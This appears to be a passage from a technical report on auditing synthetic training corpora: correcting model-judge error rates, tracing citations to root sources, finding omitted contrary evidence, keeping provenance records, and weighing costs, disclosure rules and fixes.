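true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

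Sensitivity is the share of distorted claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 20% of claims. The estimated true rate of distortion is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 17.6%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 176 are distorted, and the judge flags 159 of them. It also flags 41 of the 824 sound claims, for a total of 200 flags.

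This judge overestimates the rate of distorted claims when the true rate is below one third and underestimates it when the true rate is above one third.

Estimating sensitivity and specificity from human labels adds uncertainty to the corrected figure. Suppose people labelled 100 distorted and 100 sound claims, and the 20% comes from the 2,000 claims with an effective sample size of 690. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% range is about 12% to 23%. Judging an unlimited number of further claims would narrow it only to about 13% to 22%. Having people label another 400 sound claims would narrow it about as much, because most claims are sound and so even a small error in specificity noticeably changes the corrected figure.

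*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI and human peer review, combines this correction with clustered sampling. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study redraws 82 whole papers at random, varies the judge's sensitivity and specificity within their uncertainty, and recalculates the corrected rate. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. An auditor can do the same with questions or seeds in place of papers.

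The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J, the denominator in the formula, because the correction magnifies any mistake in the judge's measured error rates in proportion to 1/J. Suppose a judge catches 40% of errors, as the two medical judges did, and flags 10% of items. The corrected error rate is 6% if the judge's specificity is 92%, 14% if it is 95%, and 21% if it is 98%. A few dozen labelled items are too few to tell these cases apart.

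Asking the same judge the same question repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### Judges that share the generator's errors

Models from one family learn from similar data and often behave similarly. If a generator has learned a false date, a judge from the same family may have learned the same date and accept it. If the generator drops a hedge that the judge would also have dropped, the judge may not flag the omission.

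Some pipelines use one model for every step. In AFCS, Qwen3-30B-A3B extracts facts, verifies them and writes the new text. When Wang and colleagues removed the verification step, the trained model's scores on four tests fell by only 0.03 to 0.22 points. There may have been few errors to remove, the verifier may have missed errors, or the tests may not have covered them.

MeditronFO contains a similar loop. GPT-OSS-120B writes its synthetic multiple-choice questions and marks one answer to each as correct. The same model then has eight attempts to reach that answer, and the pipeline drops the question if it never does. This removes questions on which the model contradicts itself, but it doesn't catch wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

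A judge from another family is safer but can still miss errors. The two judges that missed six of ten errors in MeditronFO came from Google, while the generator came from OpenAI. Fiedler's data also show that family is not the only factor. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 4 had a J of 0.18 when it judged answers by the older Gemma 3 and 0.53 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5. Leniency towards a related model probably doesn't explain this gap, since the unrelated Mistral Large showed nearly the same one (0.09 and 0.38). Gemma 3's answers were probably harder to judge.

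The same figures are relevant to whether auditors can reuse a judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid on new material if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an item is right or wrong. In Fiedler's biology test, they also depended on which model wrote the answer. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to the other's reversed the result of a comparison, and the confidence interval did not reveal the problem. An auditor therefore needs new human labels for each generating model.

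Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that an agent reviewing a report often sees only the evidence the writer collected. The agent can therefore check whether the report fits that evidence, but not whether the search missed something.

### Following citations to root sources

To trace a claim, the auditor opens the cited document and finds the passage that supports it. If the passage presents its own data, the chain ends there. If it cites another document, the auditor repeats the step with that document. Some chains end at a page that never mentions the claim, and others lead back to an earlier document. The auditor should record these chains as unresolved, because dropping them would make the claim look better supported than it is. Greenberg traced the β amyloid claim this way by hand, and no tested tool appears to automate the whole process.

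Suppose 1,000 reports state a claim. Of these, 900 cite one of three reviews, with 300 reports citing each, and all three reviews took the claim from the same root paper. The other 100 reports cite a second root paper directly.

| What the auditor counts | Citation shares | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 equal shares | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Cited documents | 30%, 30%, 30%, 10% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
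| Root papers | 90%, 10% | 0.82 | 1.2 |

About 1.2 sources support the claim, not 1,000. That figure is too high if both papers analyse the same patients, so the auditor also has to compare the two papers' data. When a report relies on both papers, it can count as half a report for each.

Tracing errors usually make support look more independent. If the auditor wrongly assigned 90 of the 900 chains to 90 different papers, the effective number would rise from 1.2 to 1.5. Merging errors make support look less independent, so the auditor should check a sample of chains by hand and report the effective number as a range.

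Existing tracing tools have a narrower use. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches a model's output word for word against its full training data, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It finds the longest matching passages, keeps the rarest and retrieves up to ten documents for each, taking about 4.5 seconds per response. It would quickly find "vegetative electron microscopy" or a stock phrase, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output or as evidence supporting it.

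Exact matching fails on reworded text, and most synthetic text is reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, an exact-matching tool, on code with renamed variables. The true source no longer ranked first for longer snippets, because each new name broke the match. The tool can also produce false matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that OLMoTrace joins overlapping passages even when the combined passage appears nowhere in the corpus, and describes a newer tool, SimpleTrace, that checks for the combined passage first.

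### Searching for missing contrary evidence

A corpus can quote every source accurately and still omit studies that contradict them. Checking its citations will not reveal the omission, so the auditor also has to search the wider literature, preferably with a different search tool from the generator's. In Singha Roy and colleagues' audit, the agent that looked for contrary evidence read only the documents each report cited. A similar agent would have to search beyond those documents to find omitted studies.

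No published test appears to show how much contrary evidence these searches miss. Auditors could measure this by running the searches on a subject where the contrary papers are already known, such as β amyloid, for which Greenberg identified six critical papers. They could also make a rough estimate by comparing two separate searches. If one finds eight contrary papers, the other finds six, and four appear in both, the likely total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The searches found ten between them, so about two are missing. The estimate is too low if both searches favour the same well-known papers.

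The auditor then compares the corpus with the search results. If six of ten root studies support a claim and four dispute it, but only 2% of the reports mention a dispute, the corpus underreports the dispute, and checking individual citations would not reveal this.

### Training with and without the suspect text

To test whether a model learns the corpus's errors, the auditor trains one model on the full corpus and another on a version without the suspect documents. Other text of the same length replaces those documents, so that both models get the same amount of training. Each version needs several runs, because models trained on identical data can differ by chance. The auditor then asks the models about the suspect claims and about similar claims that the removal did not affect.

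Average benchmark scores are too coarse for auditing a synthetic corpus. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed each of their four datasets in turn, and only removing the human-written questions clearly lowered scores on the medical tests. Removing the synthetic patient cases made the 8-billion-parameter model's answers less preferred, but did not have this effect on the 70-billion-parameter model.

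The comparison also needs a setup where the suspect text can do harm. Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts with synthetic text, then removed the batches that SynthSentry scored as most suspicious. The small model had learned nearly all the facts before any removal, so the synthetic text had done no damage for the removal to repair. When they removed 75% of the batches, the model learned fewer facts because the removed batches included documents that contained them.

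When a trained model does state something false, the auditor can look for the origin in the training text. Ravichander and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training text, but the model got it wrong.
- Type B: the training text contained the error, or a statement that was correct only in its original context.
- Type C: the training text contained neither.

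Only type B suggests that an error came from the corpus. For eight models, 38% to 72% of the software packages they invented appeared in the training text. Some were names of private modules in one person's project. In contrast, when models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the data. Only one of the eight models, OLMo, has public training data, so the search used similar collections for the rest. Finding an error in the text also does not prove that the model learned it there, so the comparison between trained models is the stronger test.

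### Records a generator must keep

Much of this work is impossible if the developer has kept only the finished text. Rasheed and colleagues observe that ordinary logs record which tools an agent ran and which pages it opened, but not which passage supports which claim. Running the agent again does not recover the link, because it may make different choices. A usable record for each document would contain:

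- the question or seed it came from, so that auditors can group related texts
- a saved copy of every source as the generator read it
- the model version, prompt and settings at each step
- all search queries and results, including pages the generator rejected
- the exact passage behind each claim, and whether it supports, qualifies or contradicts the claim
- later edits and checks, with the model or person responsible.

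The rejected pages show whether the generator missed contrary evidence or found it and left it out. The record should also state when the generator added each citation, since some pipelines insert citations after writing the text.

AFCS shows that claim-level records are practical at scale. It stores the supporting passage for each of 312.7 million facts extracted from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. SynthSentry keeps a smaller record of each screening decision, including the threshold, the reference sample and the approver's role. Saving the sources need not take much storage either. K2-Horizon retrieved about 48 million documents for its 6 million questions, which would fit in about half a terabyte at 10 kilobytes of text each.

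Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for such records: how many claims link to evidence, how many of those links are sound, whether the record shows conflicts between sources, and how much effort a check takes. Effort is easy to overlook, but it limits how many claims an audit can cover. If searching a log takes an hour per claim, auditors can check dozens of claims but not thousands.

### Cost and coverage

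The methods that cover the most text examine it least closely.

| Method | Coverage in published work | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 60 items in MeditronFO | Specialist's time | Rare errors |
| Model judge | 200 items per dataset in MeditronFO | At least one model call per claim | Errors it shares with the generator |
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | 4.5 seconds per response, 40 terabytes of fast storage | Reworded text |
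| SynthSentry | Small test collections | About 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens | Accuracy of the text |
| Training comparison | One dataset at a time in MeditronFO | Several extra training runs | Effects smaller than chance variation |

At SynthSentry's speed, screening the 10 trillion synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon would take at least 37 million processor-hours. Myakala and colleagues measured that speed on one processor core without the usual optimisations. Running the slow part of SynthSentry only on borderline batches reduced processing time by about 62%.

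Auditors can save effort by checking the claims that matter most. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a judge requests source checks only for claims that could change its assessment of a report. For a training corpus, the obvious candidates are claims with many restatements and few root sources. Checking these finds more serious errors per hour, but their error rate overstates that of the whole corpus, so the auditor needs a separate random sample to estimate the overall rate.

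### Disclosure rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the synthetic data section of the European Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, providers state whether they generated such data for training or had others do so, what type it is, and which models produced it. For web pages they collected themselves, they list the domains that supplied the most content.

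An outsider could learn from this that several models share a generator. It would not support an audit of claims, because the template does not require seed documents, prompts, citation links or error rates. A ready-made synthetic dataset that a provider downloads, such as Nemotron-CC, also seems to belong under public datasets, so the section on synthetic data may not cover all the model-written text.

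### Fixes and the evidence for them

Once a developer has traced each document to its root source, they can cap the number of documents that rely on any one source. In the example with 1,000 reports, a cap of 100 would leave 100 for each root paper and raise the effective number of sources from 1.2 to 2. But it would delete 800 reports and could not add a third source. If the second paper is a poor study, it would still get as much weight as the first. Models also need repetition to learn a fact, so a strict cap could weaken well-established claims that happen to rest on one large trial. Nobody appears to have tested caps by root source.

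There is better evidence for rewriting from originals. Wang and colleagues compared their fact-by-fact method with two that rewrite whole passages, using the same Wikipedia articles. Text from their method covered 85% of the sampled facts, compared with 73% and 77% for the other two. In articles with at least 100 facts, it covered 83%, compared with 61% and 67%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on their text answered 29.8% of questions correctly on PopQA, which tests facts about both famous and obscure subjects, compared with 25.7% and 26.4% after the same amount of training on the other texts. The gains were largest for obscure subjects.

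These results concern omission, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the new text altered a fact. About 6% of the extracted facts were already faulty, which would be about 18 million facts if that share held throughout. Every fact came from Wikipedia, so the method does not reduce single-source dependence.

Working with smaller pieces can also introduce errors. Liu and colleagues found that when Llama rewrote long hospital notes in pieces of about 150 words, the share of original facts it preserved rose from 31% to 79%. But the share of its statements that the originals supported fell from 90% to 87%, because the model lacked the context of the full note.

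Another fix is to require each report to include the main evidence against its claims. Greenberg's simulation suggests that this would change which papers look authoritative, but nobody appears to have tested it in a training corpus. Placement may matter, since Slocum and colleagues' models learned false claims despite a notice at the top of every document. Putting contrary evidence in the same sentence as the claim might work better than listing caveats at the end. A fixed quota of contrary evidence would make settled findings look disputed, so the amount should depend on what a search for contrary studies finds.

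After any fix, people have to check a new sample. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues changed their pipeline after the clinician's review, and the model judges then flagged 9.7% to 12.2% of sampled items. These rates are lower than the earlier 16.7%, but the judges had missed more than half of the known errors. Without a second human review, the drop could reflect better data or only a more lenient checker.
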